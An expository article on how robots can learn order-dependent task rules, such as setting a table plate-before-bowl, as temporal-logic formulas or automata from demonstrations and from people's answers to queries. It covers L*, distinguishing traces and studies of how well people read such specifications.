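# Learning history-dependent tasks from people's answers and corrections

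## Tasks that depend on history, and why demonstrations leave them ambiguous

Whether a history-dependent task has been done correctly depends on the order of events, not only on the state at any one moment. Table setting is the usual example in robotics. If a household wants the plate put down before the bowl, a photograph of the table with both on it can't show whether the task was done correctly. Researchers call such tasks non-Markov because a Markov model keeps only the current state. As Shah and Shah point out in *Interactive Robot Training for Temporal Tasks*, judging these tasks requires the entire history of states.

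To do such a task, a robot needs a specification, a rule that separates acceptable executions from unacceptable ones. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes two main ways to get one. Someone can write the rule down, as a logical formula or in something easier such as structured English, or a program can learn it from examples of good (and possibly also bad) behaviour. Learning is of interest because many people know exactly how they want a table set but could not write the formula. The program that infers the rule is the learner, and the person who knows what is wanted is the teacher.

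The most natural way to teach a task is to demonstrate it, but demonstrations leave some ambiguity that more demonstrations may never remove. Explaining why requires a little notation.

### Traces and formulas

A proposition is a yes-or-no fact about one moment, such as "a plate has just gone down on the table". A trace is a finite sequence that records which propositions hold at each moment of one execution. In the examples below, only one thing happens at a time, so "plate, bowl" is a two-moment execution in which a plate goes down and then a bowl.

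Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators about time to "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Computer scientists first used it to specify concurrent programs, which may run forever. Setting a table ends, so the relevant version is LTLf, which interprets the same formulas over finite traces. The definitions here follow *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), with each formula evaluated from the start of the trace.

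- X ("next"): X bowl holds if there is a second moment and a bowl goes down at it.
- F ("eventually"): F bowl holds if a bowl goes down at some point.
- G ("always"): G ¬fork holds if no fork ever goes down.
- U ("until"): ¬bowl U plate holds if a plate goes down at some point and no bowl goes down before it.

In LTLf, the second part of an "until" formula has to happen, so an execution with neither plate nor bowl fails ¬bowl U plate. "Until" is weaker in everyday English, where "don't eat until the guests arrive" does not promise that any guests will arrive. The two parts are also easy to swap by mistake. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, the standard reference for LTLf, defines "until" correctly in its formal semantics but swaps the parts in its informal gloss.

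Formulas quickly become hard to write. Roy and Huang give the example of a delivery robot that must follow every pickup with a delivery and make no other pickup in between. The formula is G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), where the arrow means "if … then". Without the X, the pickup itself would count as a forbidden second pickup, unless the delivery came at the same moment.

### What has to be remembered

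A deterministic finite automaton (DFA, or just automaton here) can express the same rules. It has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a table that gives exactly one next state for each state and event. Some states are accepting. The automaton reads a trace event by event and accepts it if it ends in an accepting state. The classic 1959 treatment, Rabin and Scott's *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, describes such machines as black boxes that give a yes or no for each tape fed into them.

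For "no bowl before a plate", with the events plate, bowl and other, three states are enough:

- No plate yet, which is the start. A plate leads to "plate placed", a bowl leads to "violated", and any other event changes nothing.
- Plate placed. No later event leads out of this state, since once a plate is down the rule has nothing more to forbid.
- Violated. No later event leads out of this state either. Putting a plate down now does not undo the mistake.

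How strictly one reads the rule determines which states accept, but doesn't change the arrows. If the rule only forbids placing a bowl before a plate, an untouched table satisfies it, so both "no plate yet" and "plate placed" accept. The formula ¬bowl U plate also requires a plate, so only "plate placed" accepts.

A general result from John Myhill and Anil Nerode in the 1950s explains why the automaton needs three states. Take two histories, meaning two beginnings of a trace. If some continuation would make one acceptable and the other not, the automaton has to keep them in different states. Otherwise they can share a state, and in the smallest automaton they do. The smallest automaton therefore has one state for each group of histories that no continuation distinguishes, and it is unique except for the names of its states.

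Under the plate-and-bowl rule, the sequences "other" and "other, other, other" are equivalent because they get the same verdict whatever happens next. "Other" and "plate" are not equivalent, because adding a bowl breaks the rule after "other" but not after "plate". "Bowl" and "bowl, plate" are equivalent, even though the tables look different, because both have already broken the rule and no later step can change that.

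Learning a history-dependent task therefore means learning which differences in the past still matter. The theorem also makes these differences testable, because adding a continuation that separates two histories to each of them gives two complete executions to ask a teacher about. The classical query algorithms for automata rely on this. Roy and Huang note that formulas lack such a direct link between observed behaviour and the structure to be learned, which is one reason researchers use different methods to learn formulas.

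Every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts the same traces, but De Giacomo and Vardi show that some automata have no equivalent formula. For example, an automaton with two states can express "the execution has an even number of steps", but no LTLf formula can. Because automata have finite memory, they cannot express "as many bowls as plates" when there is no limit on the number of either.

A reward machine is an automaton that gives reward as it moves between states. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a robot that has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine moves from its first state to its second when the robot gets coffee. In the second state, reaching the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Breaking a decoration in either state ends the task with no reward. The reward for reaching the office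 therefore depends on what happened earlier, which an ordinary reward function can't express because it is defined only on the robot's current situation and action. Counting the machine's state as part of the situation removes this problem, so standard reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) applies. For the table, the machine could give a reward of 1 if it is in "plate placed" when the first bowl is put down, and nothing if it is in "violated".

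### Two rules that fit the same demonstrations

Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, use a pair of rules small enough to check by hand:

- Candidate 1: G ¬fork ∧ F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate)
- Candidate 2: G ¬fork ∧ F bowl

Both forbid the fork and require a bowl. Candidate 1 adds that a plate must come first. Removing a clause can only let more traces in, so every trace that satisfies candidate 1 satisfies candidate 2, and not the reverse. (One sentence in the paper by Shah and colleagues has this backwards. Their advice to a robot that is unsure between the two, which is to place the plate, then the bowl, and leave the fork alone, is right.)

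| Trace | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| plate, bowl | accepts | accepts |
| plate | rejects | rejects |
| plate, fork, bowl | rejects | rejects |
| bowl | rejects | accepts |
| bowl, plate | rejects | accepts |

Suppose the teacher demonstrates "plate, bowl" a hundred times. Both candidates accept every demonstration, so the hundredth separates them no better than the first. The automata that Shah, Li and Shah (2020) build in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* show why, because each state is labeled with the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. When a plate goes down, the automaton for candidate 1 moves to a state labeled with candidate 2. The two rules are identical from then on, so only a trace in which a bowl arrives before any plate can distinguish them.

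Correct demonstrations can rule out candidate 1 but never candidate 2. If the household's rule is candidate 1, the teacher will never put the bowl first, so candidate 2 remains possible however many demonstrations the teacher gives. If the rule is candidate 2, a single demonstration that starts with the bowl would rule out candidate 1, but a teacher who starts with the plate out of habit never gives one. The planning paper raises the same concern about a teacher who always lays the dishes before the cutlery, which could be a social convention or pure coincidence.

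A trace with only the bowl in it can separate candidates 1 and 2 if the teacher judges it. The teacher rules out candidate 1 by accepting the trace, or candidate 2 by rejecting it. A trace that one candidate accepts and another rejects is called a distinguishing trace. Whether a trace is distinguishing depends on which candidates are being compared. If a third candidate requires both a plate and a bowl in any order, "bowl" alone does not separate it from candidate 1, since both reject a table without a plate, but "bowl, plate" does.

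This ambiguity arises whenever all the examples are positive, because a rule that accepts every trace fits them perfectly. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, call the learning problem ill-posed for this reason. They also cite a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold, which implies that no learner can be sure of identifying automata or LTLf formulas exactly from positive examples, even with an endless supply. Roughly, this is because no positive example can contradict a rule that is too permissive. Gold found that the obstacle disappears when the learner is also told which traces do not belong.

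One way to resolve the ambiguity is to prefer strict rules. Roy and colleagues consider automata up to a fixed size that accept all the demonstrations, and look for one whose set of accepted traces cannot be shrunk any further. Without the size limit, the strictest rule would accept only the demonstrations. Bayesian methods similarly give more weight to the most restrictive rule that explains the data. Shah and Shah report that this worked on recordings of people setting a table, where the true rule was among the five most probable after 30 demonstrations and came first with all 71.

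But the preference for strictness, which always selects candidate 1, is an assumption about teachers that the demonstrations don't test. If the household never cared about the order, a robot trained this way still won't put out a bowl when every plate is in the dishwasher. If the robot had been allowed to ask whether a bowl on its own was acceptable, one answer would have shown which candidate was right.

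### What else a person can tell the learner

Besides demonstrating, a teacher can give four kinds of input:

- A label: the teacher looks at one execution and answers whether it is acceptable. In the theory of learning this is a membership query.
- A preference: the teacher looks at two executions and picks the better one.
- A verbal answer: the teacher replies in words to a question about the rule, such as "does the plate have to come first?"
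- A correction: the teacher stops, changes or comments on what the robot is doing, for instance by catching its arm as it carries a bowl to an empty table.

These types of feedback differ in how much ambiguity they remove. A "no" to the bowl on its own eliminates candidate 2. A preference for "plate, bowl" over "bowl, plate" eliminates neither candidate, because people can prefer an order without requiring it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list that also includes numerical ratings and descriptions of features. It defines a correction as a change that improves a stretch of behaviour, so under that definition every correction contains a preference. However, the reward functions in its experiments depend only on the current state and action, so the results do not carry over directly to history-dependent tasks.

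Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, distinguish three kinds of robot questions, and later work cites this taxonomy. In a label query, the robot performs the task and asks whether it did so correctly. In a demonstration query, it sets up a situation and asks the teacher to take over ("show me how you do it when there is no plate"). In a feature query, it asks whether some aspect of the task matters or has to be a certain way.

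To find out which of these queries people ask when they are learning, Cakmak and Thomaz showed 12 participants two videos of each of four simple tasks and let them ask whatever they liked before trying the tasks. Participants asked about 40 questions each. Of these, 82% were feature queries, 14% label queries and 4% demonstration queries, and about four in five were yes-or-no questions. In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour soda, and then answered its questions. Thirteen ranked the feature queries as the smartest, and ten ranked the label queries as the easiest to answer, although the differences in ease were not statistically significant. Answering a label query took about 3 seconds on average, compared with 24 for giving another demonstration. The robot's questions were scripted and each kind was used with only one of the three skills,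 so some of these differences may be due to the skills rather than the kinds of query.

In one label query, the robot poured cereal from a direction that was valid but awkward for a person to reach when guiding its arm by hand. None of the participants' demonstrations had come near that path, so the robot could only learn that it was allowed by trying it and asking. Demonstrations of what is not allowed are even rarer because, as Cakmak and Thomaz remark, it is unnatural to show someone what not to do.

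Labels have a weakness too, because a "no" to a long execution applies to the whole of it, even though only one step may have been wrong. Some participants in the first experiment got around this by asking whether a single step was right. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that robots do the same, performing a small part of the task and asking whether it is right so far.

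## Learning an automaton by asking whether executions are acceptable

A learner that can ask for labels must decide which executions to ask about. The classic solution is L*, an algorithm introduced in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987). The learner can ask for the label of a single trace (a membership query) or present a complete automaton and ask whether it is exactly right (an equivalence query). If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a trace that the automaton and the teacher label differently.

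### How L* works

The learner keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row belongs to a history, each column to a continuation, and each cell holds the teacher's verdict on that history followed by that continuation. The learner gives two histories the same state exactly when their rows match, and separates them if it later finds a continuation for which the teacher's verdicts differ.

Some of the histories are main histories, which stand for states. The others are extensions, each made of a main history plus one more event, and they show which state each event leads to. The steps below follow *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026), which contains the first computer-checked proof that the algorithm works.

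1. Start with the empty trace as the only main history and the only continuation. Ask about the empty trace and every one-event trace.
2. Check that the table is closed, meaning that the row of every extension matches the row of some main history. If an extension has a new row, make it a main history and ask about its own extensions.
3. Check that the table is consistent. If two main histories have the same row, they must still have the same row after the same event is added to both. If they don't, that event (followed by one of the existing continuations) separates them, so add it as a new column and ask the questions needed to fill it.
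4. Once the table passes both checks, read off an automaton. It has one state for each distinct row among the main histories. An event leads from a history's state to the state of the extended history, and a state accepts if the teacher accepted the history itself.
5. Ask whether this automaton is right. If the teacher returns a counterexample, make it and all its beginnings main histories, and go back to step 2.

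### The plate-and-bowl rule, question by question

Take the lenient reading of the rule, under which an untouched table is fine. The events are again plate, bowl and other.

The learner asks about the empty trace, "plate", "bowl" and "other", and the teacher rejects only "bowl". No main history has a rejection in its row yet, so the table isn't closed and "bowl" becomes a main history. The learner then asks about "bowl, plate", "bowl, bowl" and "bowl, other", and the teacher rejects all three. After seven questions the table is closed and consistent. The resulting automaton has two states and accepts only traces without a bowl, so the learner's first hypothesis is "never put out a bowl".

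The teacher answers the equivalence query with the counterexample "plate, bowl". The learner makes "plate" and "plate, bowl" main histories and asks six more questions to fill in their rows. The empty trace and "plate" now have the same row, since the teacher accepts both. But the teacher rejects "bowl" and accepts "plate, bowl", so adding a bowl to each gives different verdicts and the table is inconsistent. The learner adds "bowl" as a second column, which takes nine more questions. The main histories then look like this:

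| History | Verdict as it stands | Verdict with a bowl added |
|---|---|---|
| empty trace | accept | reject |
| plate | accept | accept |
| plate, bowl | accept | accept |
| bowl | reject | reject |

The three different rows correspond to "no plate yet", "plate placed" and "violated". The teacher says yes to the second equivalence query. The learner has asked 22 different membership queries and two equivalence queries in total.

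A person would find many of the 22 questions pointless. Seven of them begin with a bowl, and the learner asks all seven because it has not been told that a broken rule stays broken. Eight contain "other", which never affects the answer. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) lets the teacher state such facts beforehand as rules for rewriting traces. A single rule that deletes "other" wherever it occurs would reduce the 22 questions to 14, because the learner could work out the remaining eight answers from ones it already has. However, wrong advice can stop the algorithm from ever finding the right automaton.

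### How the number of questions grows

Suppose the smallest correct automaton has n states, there are k kinds of event, and the longest counterexample has m events. Every counterexample leads to at least one new state, so L* needs at most n equivalence queries. Every failed check of the table also produces a new state. The table therefore has at most n columns and at most n + m(n − 1) main histories. Counting the extensions too, the number of membership queries is at most

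(k + 1) · n · (n + m(n − 1)).

For the plate-and-bowl rule this gives a limit of 84 questions, well above the 22 the learner needed. With ten states, ten kinds of event and counterexamples of ten events, the limit is 11,000 questions, which is too many for a person to answer but not for a computer program.

The bound also depends on the teacher giving counterexamples, not just answering "no". *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) considers a rule that accepts exactly one sequence of n two-way choices, whose automaton has only n + 2 states. If the teacher says whether each proposed automaton is right but never gives a counterexample, the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 questions, or 1,023 for ten choices. If the teacher does give counterexamples, a single one can reveal the accepted sequence.

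### Learning a formula from equivalence queries alone

Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, learned LTLf formulas differently. Their learner uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical constraints, to find a formula up to some size that accepts all the positive examples and rejects all the negative ones. The size limit starts at one and rises by one whenever no such formula exists. When the solver finds a formula, the learner asks the teacher whether it is right. If the teacher gives a counterexample, the learner adds it to the examples and calls the solver again. Because the size limit rises only when necessary, the final formula has the smallest possible size.

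On the stricter rule ¬bowl U plate, which also requires a plate, one possible run goes as follows:

| Proposed formula | Counterexample | Teacher's verdict on it |
|---|---|---|
| plate (at the first moment) | other, plate | acceptable |
| ¬bowl (at the first moment) | other | not acceptable |
| F plate | bowl, plate | not acceptable |
| ¬bowl U plate | none | |

Three examples are enough here, and Camacho and McIlraith show that learning formulas can take exponentially fewer examples than learning automata. But their learner never asks whether a particular execution is acceptable. All four questions in this run are equivalence queries, so the teacher has to read each formula and notice any errors in it.

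### Can people answer these questions?

To answer a membership query, a person only has to judge one execution, but producing that execution to show them can be hard. Angluin's 1988 paper gives the example of a medical expert who has to classify X-rays of possible tumours. The learner would have to generate a realistic X-ray with exactly the features in the query. An equivalence query is harder for the person, because they have to understand a formula or automaton, check whether it matches what they want on every possible execution, and find a counterexample if it doesn't.

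Camacho and McIlraith assumed that LTL formulas are easier to read than automata, citing their wide use by non-experts. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) later tested how well people read and write these formulas. The study began after two of the team attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker explained LTL wrongly and nobody in the audience noticed. The team first had 90 students write and answer questions about LTL, then gave the most revealing questions to 57 other students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. When translating formulas into English, the 57 students got 23% of their answers wrong, the researchers 15%, and the 11 students 24%. When writing formulas from English sentences, they got 47%, 28% and 47% wrong, respectively.

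A common mistake was to think that "until" does not require its second part to happen. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 made this mistake, as did two of the researchers. The two readings of the plate-and-bowl rule differ on this point, so a teacher with the lenient rule in mind could approve ¬bowl U plate without noticing that it rejects an untouched table.

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, also covered LTLf. Two classes of British students who had learned about LTLf answered questions on it, as did a group of researchers, mostly from a symposium on the subject. American students who were new to temporal logic answered questions about LTL, first with only a textbook and then after a lecture. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

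| Group | Does this formula accept this trace? | Describe a formula | Write a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| British students, 2023 (22 people) | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| British students, 2024 (18) | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers (24) | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners, textbook only (31) | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Beginners, after a lecture (24) | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups did not all get the same questions, so the results are best compared within each row. In every group, judging a trace was the easiest task and writing a formula was the hardest. A membership query should be even easier, because the teacher compares the trace with what they want and doesn't have to read a formula, but neither study tested this.

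*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) came closer to testing equivalence queries. Its specifications were written in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for measured quantities and time limits. The 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, saw positions in a grid version of capture the flag, each with a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. This is only half of an equivalence query, because participants didn't have to check whether the specification also ruled out good plans.

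Participants judged 30 cases each and got 45% right on average (standard deviation 20 percentage points), where random guessing would give 33%. Translating the symbols into English or drawing the specification as a decision tree made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

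Participants also tended to err toward approval. They were mostly right about valid specifications but mostly wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop looking once they find one winning plan. This bias is particularly harmful in L*, because a "yes" to an equivalence query ends the learning. A teacher who approved the first hypothesis in the plate-and-bowl example would get a robot that never puts out a bowl.

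Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the trace judgments from *Little Tricky Logic* and found that people had more trouble with traces that broke the formula than with traces that satisfied it. So some of the same bias may affect people's answers to questions about single executions.

So far, there is only weak evidence that practice helps. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, compared three groups of people, who did active-learning exercises with feedback, without feedback, or not at all. It reports an average accuracy of 65% and no significant difference between the groups.

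### Testing on random traces instead

In 1988, Angluin doubted that experts could answer equivalence queries correctly and described a substitute. The learner draws traces at random and asks the teacher to label them. If the proposed automaton gets one wrong, that trace is the counterexample. If it gets them all right, the learner accepts the automaton.

This doesn't guarantee the exact rule, but it does limit the error. Call an automaton bad if it disagrees with the teacher on more than a fraction ε of the traces that the random source produces. A bad automaton passes q independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is less than e^(−εq). If the learner replaces its i-th equivalence query with at least

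(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

random traces, the chance of accepting a bad automaton at that point is at most δ/2ⁱ. Over all the tests these chances add up to at most δ. Computer scientists call the result "probably approximately correct".

With ε and δ both at 5%, the first test takes up to 74 traces and the second up to 88. For the plate-and-bowl rule, confirming the final automaton would therefore take four times as many answers as all the membership queries together. Engineers who use L* to model software such as network protocols also have to approximate equivalence queries, but they can get the labels by running the software. With a human teacher, a person has to label each extra trace, and a robot has to perform or at least show the execution.

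The guarantee only covers the traces that the random source tends to produce. Suppose there are three kinds of event and the learner's automaton is wrong about one sequence of ten events. A test of 500 random sequences of that length has less than a 1% chance of including it. Missing the error is serious if the sequence is something dangerous the robot might do, though it does no harm if the sequence never comes up in the household.

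Recorded demonstrations can test a proposed automaton without anyone having to answer a question, but they can only show that it is too strict. For example, a demonstration of "plate, bowl" refutes "never put out a bowl". If the correct rule is ¬bowl U plate, which requires a plate and allows no bowl before it, L* first proposes "put down a plate at some point". That is too permissive, so the learner needs someone to reject a trace such as "bowl, plate".

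We can tell from the proof by Mascherbauer and Aichernig what goes wrong when the tests miss an error. As long as the teacher's labels are correct and every counterexample is genuine, L* always stops, and its automaton is never larger than the smallest correct one. If the two have the same number of states, L*'s automaton is correct. A wrong automaton therefore has too few states, so it treats some histories as the same even though the difference between them still matters.

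### Querying an expert's behaviour

A learner can also look for these differences in an expert's behavior. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer the structure of a reward machine without seeing any rewards or verdicts. Their learner does not know which locations matter to the task, so it must also infer the propositions.

It queries the expert's policy, which is the probability of each action given the current location and the path that led there. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different paths, as when a delivery robot turns left at a junction after one path and right after another, the reward machine must be in different states after those paths. A SAT solver then looks for every combination of machine and propositions that fits the differences found so far.

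The number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Shehab and colleagues prove that paths beyond a certain length add no information, but this limit is 256 steps even for a grid of 16 cells and a machine with at most four states. Their active method therefore chooses which pairs of paths to query. It samples machines that still fit and looks for pairs of paths that about half of them send to the same state and half to different states. If the expert then behaves differently after the two paths, that rules out about half of the sampled machines.

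In one experiment, a simulated robot on a four-by-four grid had to travel repeatedly from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. With paths of up to three steps, more than 150,000 models fitted the expert's behaviour, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them. The learner then queried up to 250 pairs of paths at each longer path length. When it used samples of 100 models to choose the pairs, all 15 trials had converged on the correct solutions by length 12, leaving only models that differed in the names of states and propositions. With samples of 50, this took until length 18. Randomly chosen pairs had produced no useful constraints by length 20.

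The results were less clear-cut for the second task, patrolling four rooms in order. With samples of 200 models, 29 of 30 trials had converged by length 13, while random choice still left 378 candidates on average.

These results assume exact access to the expert's action probabilities, which a program can provide but a person can't. Shehab and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from recorded behaviour, but then a difference between the estimates for two paths could be due to chance. The method also needs an expert who already performs the task well, including after any path the learner chooses. Someone who knows how the table should be set but has never controlled the robot could still answer a membership query.

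## Questions that separate candidate specifications

L* needs a teacher who can check a whole automaton, and Camacho and McIlraith's learner needs one who can check a whole formula, which people do badly. However, a computer can compare two formulas and find an execution that one accepts and the other rejects, so the teacher only has to judge that execution. In 2026, Roy and Huang built a learner for LTLf based on these distinguishing traces that never requires the teacher to check a formula.

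### Narrowing down the candidates

The candidates that agree with every answer so far make up the version space. Suppose the household's rule is ¬bowl U plate, the teacher has accepted "plate, bowl", and the version space contains these four formulas:

| Candidate | "bowl, plate" | "other, plate" |
|---|---|---|
| plate (at the first moment) | rejects | rejects |
| F plate | accepts | accepts |
| ¬bowl U plate | rejects | accepts |
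| F bowl | accepts | rejects |

Suppose F plate is the current hypothesis. The learner picks ¬bowl U plate as a rival and finds that the two differ on "bowl, plate". The teacher rejects that trace, which rules out F plate and also F bowl, which wasn't part of the comparison. The two remaining formulas differ on "other, plate", and once the teacher accepts that trace, only the correct formula is left. Both traces also appeared as counterexamples in the run of Camacho and McIlraith's learner, but there the teacher had to come up with them.

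Real version spaces can contain millions of formulas. The full procedure goes like this:

1. Ask the teacher to label a few starting traces.
2. Generate all formulas up to a small size and keep those that fit the labels. The smallest one becomes the hypothesis.
3. Pick a rival from the version space and look for a trace on which it differs from the hypothesis.
4. If there is no such trace, the two formulas are equivalent, so discard the rival without asking anything.
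5. If there is one, ask the teacher to label it. Remove every candidate that disagrees with the answer. If that includes the hypothesis, the rival takes its place.
6. When no rival differs from the hypothesis any more, raise the size limit and continue, up to a fixed maximum.

The size of a formula is the number of its operators and propositions, with a negated proposition counting as one, so ¬bowl U plate has size 3. Roy and Huang generated the formulas by adapting a method for systems that behave randomly, from *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025). It starts with the propositions and their negations and combines smaller formulas into larger ones. It skips some obvious duplicates, such as FF plate, which means the same as F plate. It also limits how deeply temporal operators can be nested, partly because people find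 heavily nested formulas hard to interpret.

The version space holds every formula within these limits, so it includes the correct formula if that formula is small enough. LtlTalk, an earlier system that also asked people about executions that distinguished candidates, used a small set of candidates that might not include the correct formula.

### Finding a trace on which two formulas differ

One method translates both formulas into automata and combines them into a single automaton that runs the two side by side. Each state of the combined automaton is a pair of states, one from each original automaton, and the pair is accepting if exactly one of its two states is. The combined automaton therefore accepts the traces on which the formulas disagree, known as their symmetric difference. If no path leads to an accepting state, the formulas are equivalent.

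Roy and Huang use a U b and F b as an example. If a means "no bowl goes down" and b means "a plate goes down", these are ¬bowl U plate and F plate. The automaton for a U b has three states: waiting, satisfied and failed. The one for F b has only waiting and satisfied. Both start in the waiting state. A moment with only a changes nothing, and a moment with b satisfies both. A moment with neither makes the first automaton fail, while the second stays in the waiting state and accepts if b comes later. The shortest trace that distinguishes them is therefore "neither, b".

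Building both automata in full is wasteful if the formulas already differ after two moments. The other method, formula progression, builds only what it needs. After each moment, it rewrites a formula into what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. For "until", the rule is

prog(φ U ψ, e) = prog(ψ, e) ∨ (prog(φ, e) ∧ (φ U ψ)),

where e is the set of propositions that hold at that moment. In other words, either the second part is satisfied now, or the first part holds now and the whole formula still applies to the rest. So a U b becomes true if b holds, stays the same if only a holds, and becomes false if neither does. F b stays the same until b holds and then becomes true.

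The learner applies this to both formulas at once, trying all traces of one moment, then all traces of two moments, and so on:

| Trace so far | Rest of a U b | Rest of F b | What the search does |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | a U b | F b | starts here |
| a | a U b | F b | skips it, having seen this pair before |
| b, with or without a | true | true | drops it, since identical formulas can't come apart |
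| neither | false | F b | continues from here |
| neither, b | false | true | returns this trace |

At every step, the search checks whether the two formulas would give different verdicts if the trace ended there. The verdicts differ in the last row but not in the row above, where both formulas reject the trace because F b is still unsatisfied.

This search always finds a shortest distinguishing trace, which should also make the trace easier to judge. The search always ends because only finitely many pairs of rewritten formulas can arise, although in the worst case their number is doubly exponential in the length of the formulas. In practice, the learner first tries up to 5,000 short traces, which is enough to settle most comparisons. With three propositions, these include every trace up to four moments long. When Roy and Huang replaced progression with full automata, the learner asked the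 same questions and took at most 13% longer.

### Why the learner can stop without an equivalence query

Each answer rules out either the hypothesis or the rival, along with every formula equivalent to it, because equivalent formulas give the same verdict on every trace. If the teacher's answers are correct, they never rule out the correct rule. A version space with N classes of equivalent formulas therefore takes at most N − 1 questions.

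Some sets of candidates do require that many. In Angluin's example, each rule accepts a single sequence of ten two-way choices, so a "no" eliminates only one of the 1,024 candidates. But if every question splits the candidates in half, ten questions are enough. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) explains that the number of questions then grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and that no method can guarantee slower growth.

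When no remaining candidate differs from the hypothesis, all the remaining candidates are equivalent. The correct rule is one of them, so the hypothesis is correct. The learner has in effect answered its own equivalence query by comparing the hypothesis with every alternative on its list.

This only works because the list is finite. To tell F bowl apart from the rule "a bowl goes down within the first n moments", the teacher has to judge a trace in which the first bowl goes down after moment n. For any finite set of labeled traces, the rule with a large enough n gives the same labels as F bowl. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) shows that if there are at least two propositions and formulas may contain "until", some formulas can't be singled out by any finite set of labeled finite traces.

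A size limit removes the problem because a later deadline takes a longer formula to express. But if the correct rule is over the limit, the learner may end up with a wrong formula that fits every label, and the procedure won't detect the error. *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries* (2022) studies queries about data that changes over time. It proves that one class of these can be learned efficiently from membership queries alone if the learner is given the target's size in advance.

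ten Cate and colleagues also consider labels for whole patterns of traces. For "p and q hold together at some point", two patterns are enough. The teacher accepts all traces that contain such a moment and rejects all traces that don't. But a teacher who can answer these questions has more or less stated the rule. They resemble the feature queries of Cakmak and Thomaz more than a judgment about one execution.

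### Differences that no execution can show

If the learner has a model of the environment, it can restrict its questions to possible executions. Progression then also tracks the environment's state and considers only moments that can follow from it. If two formulas differ only on impossible executions, the learner treats them as equivalent and discards one.

For example, in a simulated taxi task, Roy and Huang compare "deliver the passenger" with "pick up the passenger, then deliver them". No taxi can deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up, so no question can separate the two. This effectively shrinks the version space and lowers the limit of N − 1 questions. The search for a possible distinguishing trace has to be complete, though, because a learner that only tries a sample of possible executions may miss a difference.

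The result also depends on the environment staying the same. Suppose the plates are stacked on top of the bowls, so that nobody can get a bowl out before putting a plate on the table. The learner then has no reason to ask whether a plate must come first, and it may learn a rule without that requirement. If someone later moves the bowls to a separate shelf, the robot could put them out before the plates.

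### Choosing the rival

Roy and Huang tested four ways of ordering the rivals:

- Smallest first: start with the shortest formulas.
- Closest first: start with the formulas that most often agree with the hypothesis on 200 random traces.
- Farthest first: start with those that agree with it least often.
- Even split: start with the rival whose distinguishing trace divides the version space most evenly, so that either answer eliminates many candidates.

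They also compared two stopping rules. Under the exhaustive rule, which the proof requires, the learner continues until no rival differs from the hypothesis. Under the top-3 rule, it checks only the first three rivals in each round and stops if none of them leads to a question.

The tests used 36 target formulas. Twenty of them, with sizes from 2 to 7, used three propositions and allowed any sequence of events ("free traces"). The other 16 described tasks in four simulated environments: an office, the taxi, and two small rooms in which the agent needs a key to open a door. The teacher was a program that knew the target and never made a mistake. The learner started with ten random traces for the teacher to label. Each target had five runs with different random choices.

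| Order of rivals | Labels, free traces | Labels, environments | Top-3 successes, free traces | Top-3 successes, environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | 16.2 | 12.5 | 92 of 100 | 40 of 80 |
| Closest first | 15.9 | 12.2 | 64 of 100 | 40 of 80 |
| Farthest first | 16.1 | 12.5 | 100 of 100 | 41 of 80 |
| Even split | 15.7 | 12.4 | 100 of 100 | 64 of 80 |

The label counts are averages under the exhaustive rule and include the starting traces. Under that rule, the learner found a formula equivalent to the target in every run, whatever the order of the rivals. With the smallest first, it asked an average of 6.2 questions beyond the ten starting labels on free traces and 2.5 in the environments.

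A human teacher would also have to give the starting labels, so the total number of labels is the better measure of effort. It rose from 10.6 for free-trace targets of size 2 to 20.9 for those of size 7. For the largest targets, the learner generated 3.9 million formulas on average. Halving that number 21 times leaves about two, so the learner needed roughly as many labels as perfect halving would if every formula expressed a different rule. Many of the formulas are equivalent, however, so perfect halving would need fewer.

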